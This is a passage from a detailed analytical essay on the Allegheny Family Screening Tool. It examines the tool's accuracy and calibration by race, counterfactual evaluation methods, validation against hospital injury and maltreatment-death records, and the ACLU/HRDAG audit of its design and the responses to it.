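So either Version 1 was noticeably worse at ranking children of different races against each other than children of the same race, or the published table contains an error. The table also breaks the same records down by year. The average of the yearly AUCs, weighted by the number of records, is 0.760, the same as the overall AUC, while the average for the two racial groups, weighted the same way, is 0.789. Yearly AUCs don't have to average out to the overall one, so this is not proof, but if one of the figures is wrong, it is more likely to be one for a racial group.

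The pattern does not recur in Version 2. If 44% of its validation sample was Black, as in the full data set, the published AUCs imply an AUC of about 0.76 for mixed pairs, between the figures for the two groups. On average, Version 2 ranked children of different races about as well as children of the same race.

That average of BN and NB could hide a wide gap between them. The developers do not appear to have published the two separately. BN is probably higher, since Black children tend to get higher scores. Equalizing the two would then mean lowering Black children's scores relative to those of other children. Correcting the calibration gap would mean raising them, because Black children entered placement more often than others with the same high score. A county could not satisfy both criteria, and it would have to use race in the calculation to satisfy either. When Kallus and Zhou adjusted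 one group's scores in the COMPAS data to equalize the two cross-group figures, the overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730.

The critics' charge about fairness applies more to PATTERN than to the AFST. A US Justice Department report called PATTERN "neutral" on race because its AUCs were nearly equal across groups. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that their AUCs were unequal, said which group the tool served less well, and gave relative risks by race. But their within-group AUCs do not show how the tool ranks Black children against white children, a comparison that a hotline with a single threshold for everyone makes every day.

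### Outcomes that depend on the county's decisions

All of these calculations take the recorded outcomes as given, although, as described earlier, those outcomes depend partly on the county's own decisions.

The developers understood the difficulty, and in the Version 1 report they compared their task with predicting which patients will return to a hospital. Researchers can build such a model on patients who received no follow-up care, so the data show what happens without help. No such data exist for child protection, because the county acts on about half of the referrals. Since Version 2 dropped re-referral, the score has estimated only the chance of placement if the county investigates. A call screener would also want to know what is likely to happen if the county doesn't investigate.

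Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, use a school example to explain how an intervention can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose a model perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. The school tutors only boys, and every tutored student passes. Judged against the exam results, the model seems to make false predictions about boys, even though it correctly predicted what would have happened without tutoring. Similarly, an investigation may lead to help that prevents a family from being reported again, and a standard test would then count a high score for that family as a mistake.

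The four researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, included Alexandra Chouldechova, who had led the 2018 study of the AFST. They used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, with over 1,000 variables for each, and predicted re-referral within six months. They did not predict placement. A county can place a child only after an investigation, so the data cannot show the risk of placement without one.

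They built two models. One learned from all calls, whatever staff had decided. The other learned only from screened-out calls, to estimate the risk of re-referral if nobody investigates. They then tested both in several ways, including a "doubly robust" method that estimates what would have happened if staff had screened out every call. For each call, it calculates

s + (y − s) / (1 − π) if staff screened the call out, or s if they screened it in

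where s is the predicted risk without an investigation, y is 1 if a re-referral followed and 0 if not, and π is the estimated chance that staff would screen in such a call. Suppose staff screened out a call of a kind that they screen in 75% of the time. The prediction error for that call counts four times, because it stands in for three similar calls that staff investigated. The method gives the right answer on average if either the risk estimates or the estimates of staff decisions are correct, even if the other set is wrong.

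The model trained on all calls looked better when tested against the recorded outcomes, but the model trained on screened-out calls ranked cases better and was better calibrated under the doubly robust test. Coston and colleagues found the same reversal in 100,000 simulated cases. They knew the true outcome of each simulated case under both decisions, so they could confirm that the doubly robust test gave the right result.

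The conclusion about race also changed. Judged by the recorded outcomes, the model trained on screened-out calls was poorly calibrated between Black and white cases. Under the doubly robust test, it was well calibrated for both. Staff had investigated Black cases more often, so an investigation might have changed the outcome in more of those cases. The model trained on all calls underestimated the risk for both groups.

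The researchers also tested how well both models predicted which children in investigated cases were later placed. The model trained on all calls had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the other had 0.62. If each model had been used to screen in about half of the calls, as staff did, the first would have identified only about half of the cases that led to placement and the second 73%.

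These results are for two other models, not the AFST. Both predicted re-referral rather than placement, which is probably why their AUCs for placement are so far below 0.76. The AFST's placement model also never mixed screened-in and screened-out children, so it did not have the flaw that Coston and colleagues found in the model trained on all calls. Their warning about testing still applies, because on this county's own data the worse model scored better on standard measures, and those measures gave the wrong result about calibration by race.

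*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) used the same hotline data to adjust a model so that its error rates, estimated as if nobody had investigated, would differ by no more than one percentage point between groups. When one kind of error was weighted much more heavily than the other, the adjusted model could give every call the same prediction. Such a model satisfies the fairness rule, because flagging everyone or no one gives every group the same error rates, but it is useless to a call screener.

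The doubly robust method assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the screening decision and the later outcome. Coston and colleagues thought this was reasonable because the data contained the allegations and the screeners' ratings of risk and danger, but they acknowledged that nobody can test it. A caller's tone, or a detail that never reached the record, could violate the assumption. The method also cannot cover calls that staff were certain to investigate, which include the most serious ones. It works here only with re-referral, the outcome that the developers dropped in Version 2.

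## Checks against hospital injuries and child deaths

Because the model was trained on placements, it might predict the county's response rather than the danger to a child. To address this concern, the developers also compared its scores with harm recorded outside the child welfare agency, including injuries treated at a hospital and deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment. If high-scoring children are also hurt more often, the scores reflect more than the agency's usual decisions.

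### The hospital records

The Version 1 report, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, used records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, and two of the hospital's doctors helped write the part that used them. A third party matched the hospital's patients with children named in GPS referrals, using names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Of the 64,371 children referred between April 2010 and May 2016, 16,371 (about a quarter) had visited the emergency department or stayed at the hospital between February 2002 and December 2015. The researchers dropped 33,081 hospital records (19%) for lacking a diagnosis or an admission time.

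Vaithianathan and colleagues reused the same data for Version 2 and called the coverage "near universal" because most children in the county use this hospital. That description seems too strong, since three quarters of the referred children had no match in the hospital data. Some of these children never needed a hospital, but others went elsewhere or had records that failed to match, and they count them all as uninjured.

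### Version 1: score 20 against score 1

| Hospital event | Children with a 20 | Children with a 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical assault | 3.14% | 0.18% | 17 |
| Self-inflicted injury (ages 7 to 17) | 0.65% | 0.03% | 21 |
| Accidental fall | 5.25% | 3.79% | 1.4 |

The row for falls makes the other two more convincing. If high-scoring families used this hospital more, or were easier to match, their children should also have had many more recorded falls. The ratio of 1.4 for falls could reflect some of that, but an effect of that size would not explain a 17-fold difference in assaults.

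A bigger problem is timing, because the developers took the highest placement score each child had ever received and counted injuries from any year, including injuries that came before the score. A hospital visit can lead to a report, and a history of reports raises later scores. Children with many referrals are also more likely to have a high top score, because each referral is another chance to reach 20. And the assault codes cover injuries inflicted by anyone, including another teenager or a police officer, so some of these injuries had nothing to do with the child's family.

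The developers partly addressed timing in a separate comparison. For children with each type of injury, they averaged the highest placement score from the two years before the hospital event and, separately, from the two years after it. They excluded referrals from the first 30 days after the event because the hospital visit might have caused them.

| Hospital event | Average score, two years before | Average score, two years after |
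|---|---|---|
| Accidental fall | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Physical assault | 15.0 | 15.1 |
| Self-inflicted injury | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| Abandonment or neglect | 17.2 | 18.6 |
| Adverse effect of medication | 14.8 | 12.9 |

For assaults, scores were similar before and after the injury. Children treated for an assault injury already had higher scores beforehand than children treated for a fall, which is what the developers needed to show. For self-harm, scores were about two and a half points higher after the event, probably in part because self-harm leads to mental health treatment, which Version 1 counted among its predictors. Self-harm may therefore have raised later scores, which would explain part of the 21-fold difference. The figures for abandonment or neglect are the highest, but they are based on 13 cases before the event and 11 after.

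The 74 children in the medication row had about the same average score beforehand as the assault cases, even though a bad reaction to a drug is not usually a sign of abuse. With so few children, this could be noise, but the score may also pick up children who are ill or in psychiatric treatment.

### The 2020 study

In August 2020, Vaithianathan and colleagues published a fuller analysis of the linked records in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Four of the five authors had worked on the 2018 study of the tool, and the fifth, Rachel Berger, was one of the hospital doctors who had helped with the Version 1 check. The team followed 47,305 referred children and compared those in the top 5% of risk with those in the bottom half.

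| Hospital encounter | Top 5%, per 100 children (95% confidence interval) | Bottom 50%, per 100 children (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 (13.1 to 15.9) | 4.9 (4.7 to 5.2) |
| Abuse-related injury | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.6) | 0.2 (0.2 to 0.3) |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) | 0.1 (0.1 to 0.1) |

These differences are large, but the top group is small, and abuse-related injuries are rare even there. Out of 1,000 referred children, about 50 would be in the top group and about 500 in the bottom half. One child in each group would have an abuse-related injury on record, so the bottom half would account for as many of these injuries as the top group, even though the risk per child is much lower.

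The study describes 60% of the children as Black, but only 44% of the Version 2 records belong to Black children. These figures could both be true only if non-Black children had nearly twice as many referrals each as Black children. It seems more likely that someone switched the labels for Black and non-Black children, since a figure of 40% Black would fit the county's other data.

In AUT's press release *algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, Vaithianathan said that the study settled "a longstanding debate" over whether removal from home is a fair proxy for harm. The study does show that the score predicts more than the agency's own behavior, but it doesn't establish how much of the score reflects danger and how much reflects the agency. According to the release, there had been no earlier evidence linking high scores to hospital admissions, but the developers had published such evidence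 in 2017 and 2019.

### Version 2 and the odds ratios by race

For Version 2, the developers tried to account for whether injuries came before or after the referral. They gave each child either the highest score on record or the score from one randomly chosen referral, and they counted either all injuries or only those after the referral. The cleanest of the four combinations is the random score with later injuries, because it doesn't favor children with many referrals and the score always precedes the injury. Vaithianathan and colleagues showed these results only as charts, and reported that injuries, abusive injuries and suicide-related visits all rose with the score.

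They gave odds ratios for a different comparison, between referrals that met the high-risk rule and all others. If 5 of 100 children have an injury, the odds of injury are 5 to 95. The odds ratio is the odds in the high-risk group divided by the odds in the other group. When an event is rare, this is close to the ratio of the two rates.

| Encounter after the referral | All children (95% confidence interval) | Black children | Non-Black children |
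|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 (1.67 to 1.80) | 1.41 (1.35 to 1.48) | 1.89 (1.79 to 2.00) |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 (1.34 to 1.59) | 1.23 (1.10 to 1.37) | 1.60 (1.41 to 1.83) |
| Suicide-related | 1.71 (1.48 to 1.97) | 1.30 (1.05 to 1.60) | 2.23 (1.83 to 2.72) |
| Cancer | 1.23 (0.95 to 1.61) | 0.90 (0.61 to 1.32) | 1.68 (1.16 to 2.43) |

The odds ratio of 1.46 for abusive injury is much smaller than the ninefold difference that AUT announced a year later. Much of the gap comes from the choice of groups. The table compares referrals covered by the high-risk rule, about a quarter of the total, with all the others, including children who just missed the threshold. These smaller numbers are the relevant ones for judging the county's rule.

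The ratio is lower for abusive injury than for injuries in general, which is odd. A score that detects danger at home should have a higher ratio for abusive injury, as it did in the Version 1 figures and in the 2020 study. The developers did not comment on this.

All three injury ratios are lower for Black children, consistent with the AUC gap described earlier. The difference for injuries in general is far too large to be due to chance. The other two differences are less certain than the intervals suggest, because the table counts referral records, so one injured child can appear several times.

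Vaithianathan and colleagues took this to mean that the scores of non-Black children were more strongly correlated with later hospital visits. That is correct, but the increase in risk implied by an odds ratio also depends on the rate among children without a flag. The report does not give the actual rates, but suppose that 4% of non-Black children without a flag later have an injury. An odds ratio of 1.89 gives 7.3% for those with a flag, an increase of 3.3 percentage points. If the rate for Black children without a flag is 8%, an odds ratio of 1.41 gives 10.9% for those with one, an increase of 2.9 points. The increases would be nearly the same, and flagged Black children would still have more injuries than flagged non-Black children.

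So the ratios alone do not support the conclusion in AUT's press release that the tool is "particularly sensitive" to the risk of white children and that the county may be under-protecting them. To show that, the researchers would need to compare injury rates for Black and white children with the same score. That comparison would also help explain why, in the 2018 study, Black children who scored 20 entered placement more often than white children who did. If the two groups had similar injury rates at that score, the extra placements of Black children would seem to reflect how the county responds more than how much danger the children face.

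### The cancer test

The developers included cancer as a "placebo" test. Maltreatment does not cause cancer, so a score that tracks maltreatment should not correlate with it. A correlation would suggest that the score reflected something else, such as general ill health or how often a family uses the hospital. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation and concluded that the tool identified children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only".

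The test is too weak to support the word "only". The interval for all children runs from 0.95 to 1.61, which includes both 1 (no effect) and 1.46, the odds ratio for abusive injury. Among non-Black children, the odds ratio for cancer is 1.68, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abusive injury, and its interval excludes 1. The developers mark this result as statistically significant in their table but do not mention it in their text.

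Chance is one possible explanation. The width of the intervals implies that only about 250 of the 82,211 records had a later cancer visit, and roughly half of those were for non-Black children. If some of those children had several referrals, the true interval is wider and could include 1.

There could also be a real connection that has nothing to do with abuse. A child in cancer treatment often sees doctors and nurses, who must report suspected neglect, and parents who miss appointments may face an allegation of medical neglect. Version 2's predictors include earlier allegations of that kind. The table includes any cancer visit after the referral, so the cancer may have begun before the referral. Differences in hospital use are another possible explanation, though a children's hospital probably treats most of the county's young cancer patients wherever they live.

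If ill health or hospital use explains the cancer result, it probably inflates the injury ratios for non-Black children too. The racial gap in those ratios would then be smaller than it looks, but the cancer figures are too imprecise to show how much smaller. In the 2020 study the developers again found no association with cancer, but that result was for all children together, and opposite results like the 0.90 and 1.68 here can offset each other in a combined figure.

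### Deaths and near-deaths

A Pennsylvania law known as Act 33 requires a review when a child dies or nearly dies from suspected maltreatment. The county most wants to prevent these cases, but there are too few of them to build a model on. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services report counts 127 children in the referral data who were ever involved in such a case, including some whom nobody reported until after the event. Only 21 had a referral more than 50 days before the event, early enough for the county to have acted, and staff had screened out 10 of those 21.

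The developers could calculate a placement score for 18 of those earlier referrals, and half scored 15 or higher, compared with about 30% of all children's records. With so few cases, half or more would score that high by chance about 6% of the time.

For a larger sample, the developers used all the cases, whether the referral came before or after the event, and fitted this equation:

chance of an Act 33 case = Φ(−3.24 + 1.47 × predicted chance of placement)

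As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The equation gives about 1 in 1,000 for a child with a 10% predicted chance of placement and about 6 in 1,000 for a child with a 50% chance. The relationship is statistically solid, but part of it may reflect reverse causation, because a near-death can lead to a placement and a longer county record, which both feed into later scores.

Version 1's "mandatory" class included 60 of the 123 Act 33 cases with a risk class (49%) while covering 24% of referrals. The developers chose the threshold to catch these cases, so the 49% is not an independent test of that threshold. They described the cases as a proxy for high-risk families, not as deaths the tool would have prevented.

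For Version 2, the researchers counted only events more than 50 days after the referral and estimated how much the risk rises with each extra point on the 1-to-20 scale.

| Model | Added risk per point, per 1,000 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.074 (0.040 to 0.108) |
| Random forest | 0.070 (0.035 to 0.104) |
| Logistic regression | 0.061 (0.025 to 0.097) |
| XGBoost | 0.059 (0.022 to 0.095) |

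All four are above zero, so higher scores go with more deaths and near-deaths. At the LASSO model's rate, a score of 20 goes with about 1.4 more cases per 1,000 than a score of 1.

LASSO has the highest figure, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged that the differences were not significant. Logistic regression was clearly the worst of the four models at predicting placement, yet it scores higher than XGBoost here. Because this test cannot detect a difference that large, it gives no reason to prefer any one of the other three models over the rest.

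### Injuries as a measure of harm

Hospital records also have gaps and biases. Most referrals that call screeners decide on are about neglect, and a child who is hungry or left alone may never have an injury. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse* found that 70% of infants on Medicaid whom doctors had diagnosed with maltreatment had no earlier injury on record. The hospital checks therefore provide little evidence about whether the score finds neglected children.

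Doctors also use judgment when they record an injury as abuse. The US Preventive Services Task Force has warned that clinicians may report abuse disproportionately in Black, Hispanic, Indigenous and one-parent families, according to The Hospitalist. The size of the effect is uncertain. In a study summarized in BlackDoctor's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates*, Black patients had 1.10 times the odds of a suspected-abuse record after researchers adjusted for income and type of hospital. A bias of that size could not produce the differences between high and low scorers, but it could distort comparisons between racial groups. If doctors record abuse too readily in Black children whatever their score, the extra cases among low scorers pull the odds ratio toward 1.

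Counts of all injuries depend less on whether a doctor suspects abuse, but they include injuries with other causes. *Racial and ethnic differences in pediatric unintentional injuries requiring hospitalization* (Jeffries, Puls and Hall) found that children from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely to need a hospital for accidental injuries, and gave differences in their surroundings as a likely reason. Children with low scores can also be hurt on a dangerous road. Poorer families may take a child to an emergency room when a richer family would go to a pediatrician. Income also affected Version 1's scores, because that version used public benefits records.

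Better evidence on some of these points comes from a Colorado county that uses a similar tool by the same developers. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran a randomized trial there with 4,681 children, as part of a research program led by the Allegheny tool's developers. (They give the Allegheny tool's AUC as 0.72, citing an internal county report from 2019; the published figure is 0.76.) They had records from hospitals across the state, so a family's choice of hospital mattered much less. They also excluded the first 30 days after a referral, because an investigation can lead to a doctor's visit. Among families whose scores staff could not see, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The pattern was similar across racial and income groups, but fewer than 4% of the children were Black, so the trial cannot settle the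 question about race in Allegheny County.

None of these correlations shows where a threshold should be. To set one, a county would need to know how much an investigation reduces the danger at each score, and an investigation would not help every child at high risk. AUT suggested in a press release that more intervention for high-scoring children might reduce harm. In the Colorado trial, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% when staff could see the score, although they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills also estimated the effects of making investigation mandatory above a certain score, and concluded that staff who saw the score but made their own decisions would probably do better.

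## The ACLU audit of the tool's design

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the Allegheny tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that does statistical work on human rights cases, and published *The Devil is in the Details* in 2023. The auditors included Marissa Gerchick and Aaron Horowitz of the ACLU, who were also among the authors who objected to the use of AUC. The auditors mainly argue that the developers presented policy decisions as technical ones.

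HRDAG's later summary, *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, attributes the ACLU's involvement to the Justice Department's concern about parents with disabilities. The dates don't fit that account, because the auditors received the county's data in July 2021, more than a year before families filed the complaints that preceded the federal inquiry. The summary also lists race among the factors in the score, although the county left it out.

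### The data and the rebuilt scores

The county gave the auditors anonymous records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 variables. The dataset was about the same size as the one the developers had used for Version 2 and was split into training and test sets in the same proportions. It included a few thousand records that the developers had not used and lacked a small number that they had used. The auditors also received the weights of several versions of the model and three months of data from its daily use in early 2021.

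Most of the audit concerns the model in use in July 2021. The ACLU calls this model "Version 2.1" because the developers built it the same way as Version 2 but with slightly different weights. The county does not use that name. The auditors use "Version 3" for a later model, but the county's documents and Rittenhouse and colleagues date Version 3 to July 2019, so the auditors' Version 2.1 may be the model the county calls Version 3.

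The auditors rebuilt the scores by applying the 2021 weights to the old referrals and converting each child's predicted probability into a score from 1 to 20. They then took the highest score in each household and applied the county's default rules from October 2019.

The results therefore show what the tool would have recommended for families referred before it existed. In a summary for the public, Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues explain that they write "could have" because they could not run the analysis on the actual numbers of Black and non-Black families. They also could not test Version 1 or their Version 3 in the same way, because they had no training data for either. The flag rates also don't account for decisions by staff, who can override the default.

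### One score for a whole household

Under those rules, the tool would have labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households high-risk. The gap is about the same as in Version 1's "mandatory" class. The audit's other figures imply that about 43% of the households were Black, which gives an overall flag rate of about 26%. That is close to the 24% the developers reported for Version 2, so the auditors seem to have rebuilt the scores correctly.

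The gap is much smaller when each child keeps an individual score. The ACLU found that similar shares of Black and non-Black children received each score, except at 1 and 20. Using the highest score in the household raised scores for both groups, but more for Black households.

Household size is part of the reason. A child has about a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of n children reached 18 would be

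1 − 0.85ⁿ

or 28% for two children, 39% for three and 56% for five. Siblings share parents and a household history, so their scores tend to be close together and the real chances are lower. For referrals with five or more individual records, the auditors found that the tool would have flagged 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black ones.

Household size does not explain the whole gap, because Black households also had higher scores on average than non-Black households with the same number of children. The auditors' definition of a Black household may explain some of it. Like the county, they counted a household as Black if at least one person in it was recorded as Black, so a mixed-race child may count as non-Black in the comparison of children but belong to a Black household in the comparison of households. Chouldechova and colleagues had found that mixed-race children were especially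 likely to get a high score without a later placement.

The auditors describe a hypothetical family with a 5-year-old who scores 5, a 10-year-old who scores 10 and a 15-year-old who scores 18. The hotline report is about the 5-year-old. The call screener sees only a high-risk label, although the 5-year-old has one of the lowest scores on the scale. The county could instead show all three scores, or only the score of the alleged victim.

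Using the highest score is defensible. County staff must assess every child on a referral, a rule that predates the tool, and the developers had called the choice of which child to record as the victim "somewhat arbitrary". The county would want to know if the 15-year-old was in danger, even if the caller was worried about another child. But the same reasoning supports showing all three scores, so that the screener could see which child had the highest score.

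The auditors also object to dividing predicted risks into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 means that a child's predicted risk is in the top 5% of the 2010 to 2014 test records, but a screener could easily take it to mean that placement is nearly certain. Citing the 2018 study of Version 1, the ACLU puts the placement rate for that score at less than 50%, while the developers' chart for Version 2 shows about 55%. Chouldechova and colleagues had themselves called the division into 20 groups "not a principled decision". Equal groups also hide how far apart the predictions are. Where many children have nearly the same predicted risk, a tiny increase can add a point or two to the score, while near the top one point can represent a large difference in risk.

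#### Measuring the tool as staff see it

The developers tested scores child by child, but staff see one result per household. The auditors therefore compared six combinations of score and outcome. For the score, they used the child's own score, the highest score in the household, the alleged victim's score, or the high-risk and low-risk labels. For the outcome, they counted either that child's placement or the placement of any child on the referral.

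The tool often performed best when the auditors measured it as the developers had, one child at a time. With the household score or label, AUC was sometimes lower, the false positive rate higher and the racial differences larger. The auditors also calculated Kallus and Zhou's cross-group AUC and found significantly worse results for Black people under all six combinations. This probably means that the tool too often gave higher scores to Black children who stayed at home than to non-Black children who were placed.

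### Records that families cannot outgrow

Some of the model's variables, which the auditors call "ever-in" variables, record whether a person has ever appeared in a county system. A parent who spent one night in the county jail still has that entry 20 years later, even if the case never led to a conviction. The parent can do nothing to change the entry, and because families cannot see their scores, they cannot find out whether it is wrong.

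| Record for anyone in the household | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| Ever in juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Ever eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The public benefits row is relevant mainly to Version 1, because the developers later removed much of that data. Taken together, those variables would also have done little to distinguish families, since 97% and 80% of households were marked. Data on each program could still have carried some information.

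The racial imbalance is largest for juvenile probation. Black children named as alleged victims were almost three times as likely as white ones to have been on probation before the referral or to be on it at the time. Of the households with such a record, 69% were Black, and the tool would have labeled most of them high-risk. The ACLU attributes the imbalance to biased policing and courts. The percentages alone cannot show how much of it comes from bias, but if the variable is unfair, the harm falls mostly on Black families.

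Larger households are again at a disadvantage. Each extra person makes it more likely that someone in the household has a jail or probation record, and the highest-score rule then applies the highest score to everyone.

### Behavioral health and disability

The 2021 model gave weight to three behavioral health variables. One recorded whether the alleged victim had any history in the county's behavioral health data, and another recorded the same for the alleged perpetrator. The third, the number of days since a parent had last used behavioral health services, is the only one that changes with time.

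To measure the effect, the auditors looked for people whose records were identical except for the entry on the alleged perpetrator's behavioral health. They found several matches in both the old referrals and the 2021 data. Those with a behavioral health record scored 0 to 3 points higher. Three points could raise a referral's score from 15 to 18, which would lead the software to mark it for investigation by default. An increase from 13 to 16 would not trigger any default.

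These few matches are enough to show how the model's arithmetic works, but they don't show how often a record changes the outcome for a real family. A behavioral health record is also an imperfect sign of disability, because it covers treatment for addiction and short-term mental health problems as well as lasting conditions, and it leaves out people who pay for private care. The finding is therefore better supported for parents who use public treatment than for disabled parents in general. Unlike the 2021 model, the auditors' Version 3 included specific diagnoses, as Version 1 had.

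### Building the model without these variables

The auditors then removed each set of variables and retrained the model by the same procedure.

| Variables removed | AUC | Reported effect on high-risk flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.739 | Racial gap of 17.4 points among referrals with five or more records |
| "Ever-in" variables | 0.737 | That gap falls to 15.6 points |
| Juvenile probation | 0.737 | Share of households with a probation record that the tool flags falls by more than 10% |
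| Behavioral health | Less than 0.01 lower | |
| All three sets | Less than 0.01 lower | |

The starting AUC of 0.739 is about 0.02 below the 0.760 the developers published for Version 2. Slight differences in the records may explain part of the gap.

Among households with referrals of the largest size, the original model flags 474 of every 1,000 Black households and 300 of every 1,000 non-Black households, a difference of 174. Removing the "ever-in" variables reduces the difference to 156. It also lowers the AUC by 0.002, which means the model puts two more pairs out of every 1,000 in the wrong order.

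That improvement has little downside, but it leaves about nine tenths of the gap, probably because other variables carry much of the same information. For example, a family with a jail record may also have more prior referrals, and the retrained model can give those more weight.

The change would mostly alter which families the tool flags, with little effect on how many. The score is a rank, so if the auditors again divided the children into 20 equal groups after retraining, about 15% of them still scored 18 or more. For every child who dropped out of that range, another moved in.

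### When the choice of model is a policy decision

Computer scientists call it "model multiplicity" when several models predict about equally well from different variables. The auditors argue that developers cannot choose between such models by accuracy. Someone has to decide whether a juvenile record should count against a family, and in Allegheny County the developers did so by optimizing AUC. The auditors make the same point about the t-ratio cut-offs in Version 1, which the developers had called "rather arbitrary" in a footnote.

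The developers' own choices support this argument. According to the ACLU, they chose the largest LASSO penalty for Version 2 whose AUC was within one standard error of the highest, accepting a small loss of AUC in return for a simpler model. When they left race out of Version 1, the published AUC for placement fell by 0.005, more than twice the loss from removing the "ever-in" variables.

To address concerns about racial bias, the developers left criminal history and ZIP codes out of the model they built for Los Angeles County, but they kept using such data in the Pittsburgh area, according to Youth Today's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, a copy of an Associated Press story from March 2023. Los Angeles may have different data and needs, but it is hard to call the use of criminal records a technical necessity when the same team has built a tool without them.

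#### Similar AUC at the high-risk threshold

The weak point in the argument is the claim that the alternative works "about equally well". The auditors judged this by AUC, which measures performance across the whole range of scores, while the county's default applies only to the highest scores. They knew that AUC was an imperfect measure and used it because the developers had. That choice is fair for challenging the developers, but a county considering the alternative would also need to know how well it performs among the highest scores.

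AUC is the average, over all placed children, of the share of other children whom each one outscores. A 0.002 drop in AUC is therefore a total loss of 2 across 1,000 placed children. A placed child who moves from the middle of the group scoring 18 to the middle of the group scoring 17 falls behind roughly 5% of the other children, a loss of 0.05. So 40 of the 1,000 could drop out of the high-risk range without AUC falling by more than 0.002, because 40 × 0.05 = 2. More could drop out if the new model did better in the middle of the scale, where there is no default.

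Nothing suggests that this happened. The alternative might even catch more placements among its highest scores. Counting how many placed children each model flags, separately for Black and non-Black families, would test this. If the counts were nearly equal, the case for dropping the variables would be strong. If the alternative missed 40 more children in every 1,000, the county would face a harder policy decision, because it would have to weigh those children against the smaller racial gap.

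#### Whether unequal flag rates show bias

If 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households later had a child placed, a model that predicted every placement perfectly would produce exactly the flag rates in the audit. A difference in flag rates alone therefore does not show that a model treats one group worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, similarly argue that a disparity in investigations may be warranted if the groups differ in risk.

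The published evidence on placements doesn't settle whether the racial gap in flags is wider than the gap in outcomes. Chouldechova and colleagues found modest racial differences in placement rates, which suggest that it may be. Their calibration results suggest the opposite, since the highest-scoring Black children had scores that were too low relative to their placement rates.

The auditors reject placements as a standard, because placements depend on the county's own decisions, which the tool influences. Evidence from Michigan supports their concern. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Baron and colleagues, which found that calls there about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If something similar is true in Allegheny County, a model trained on placements will have learned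 this disparity, and good calibration would only show that the model had reproduced it accurately. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite research that attributes much of the national disparity to real differences in risk, linked to poverty.

The 33% and 20% figures are best read as a measure of who the tool's defaults would burden. The auditors said they did not mean to show whether the tool was "fair". HRDAG later wrote in a headline that the analysis "confirmed the bias", which goes further than the audit did.

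### Replies from the county and the developers

Gerchick and colleagues sent their paper to the county for comment on January 23, 2023, and again on February 22. They say that neither the county nor the tool's designers replied.

In the March 2023 news story, the county's spokesman, Mark Bertolet, would not answer detailed questions about criticism of the data, including the ACLU's, and said that the county does not comment on legal matters. The county defended its use of disability-related data in general. It said it had counted Supplemental Security Income partly because children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect, and that social workers elsewhere also consider parents' mental health. County officials also said that the tool uses only data that social workers can already look up, and that they had removed some variables over time, including welfare benefits and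 birth records.

None of this addresses the retrained models. Social workers may be able to look up a record, but that doesn't mean it should automatically add points to every family's score. A variable can also be relevant to a child's safety and still add almost nothing to a model with hundreds of others. The developers' replies, also by email, were narrower. They told the reporters that the "rather arbitrary" footnote referred to their exploration of over 800 variables more than five years earlier. Asked why their models differed from county to county, they pointed to their published methods reports, according to Youth Today.

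Later that year, Putnam-Hornstein told the ABA Journal that the score is one piece of a larger review and that "the tool is advisory only". This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the audit's flag rates as investigation rates, but it understates the force of the high-risk default.

The auditors returned to the subject in December 2023 with *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk*, published in the magazine *Logic(s)* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023). They begin with the investigations that follow a flag. More than three million US children go through one each year, they write, and most of the cases close without a finding of maltreatment. Families describe the investigations as frightening and stigmatizing. The auditors think each wrong flag does real harm and doubt that the investigations help much, and both views matter for the choice of threshold.

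In its fullest later statement, an April 2024 review of research on such tools, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that the AFST was reducing racial disparities, based on studies of staff decisions before and after its introduction. The review does not cite the audit. Both could be right, because a tool that would flag Black households more often if used without staff judgment may still lead to a smaller racial gap than staff produced without it.

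The department also said it might change how it presents the scores, for example by showing separate scores for several possible outcomes. It did not mention showing a separate score for each child.

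## What call screeners did with the scores

The ACLU's flag rates don't include staff decisions. A software error gave researchers an unplanned test of how closely those decisions follow the score.

### The fault in the first scores

From the launch in August 2016 until December 2017, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. The main cause was a set of database queries that returned zeros instead of the real values, so a family with several earlier referrals could be scored as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 referrals from those months. They left out referrals that staff had to investigate by law and those about families with an open investigation. They calculated the score each referral should have had and compared it with the one displayed.

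Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. In a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) report that scores were off by more than 5 points in only 10% of cases.

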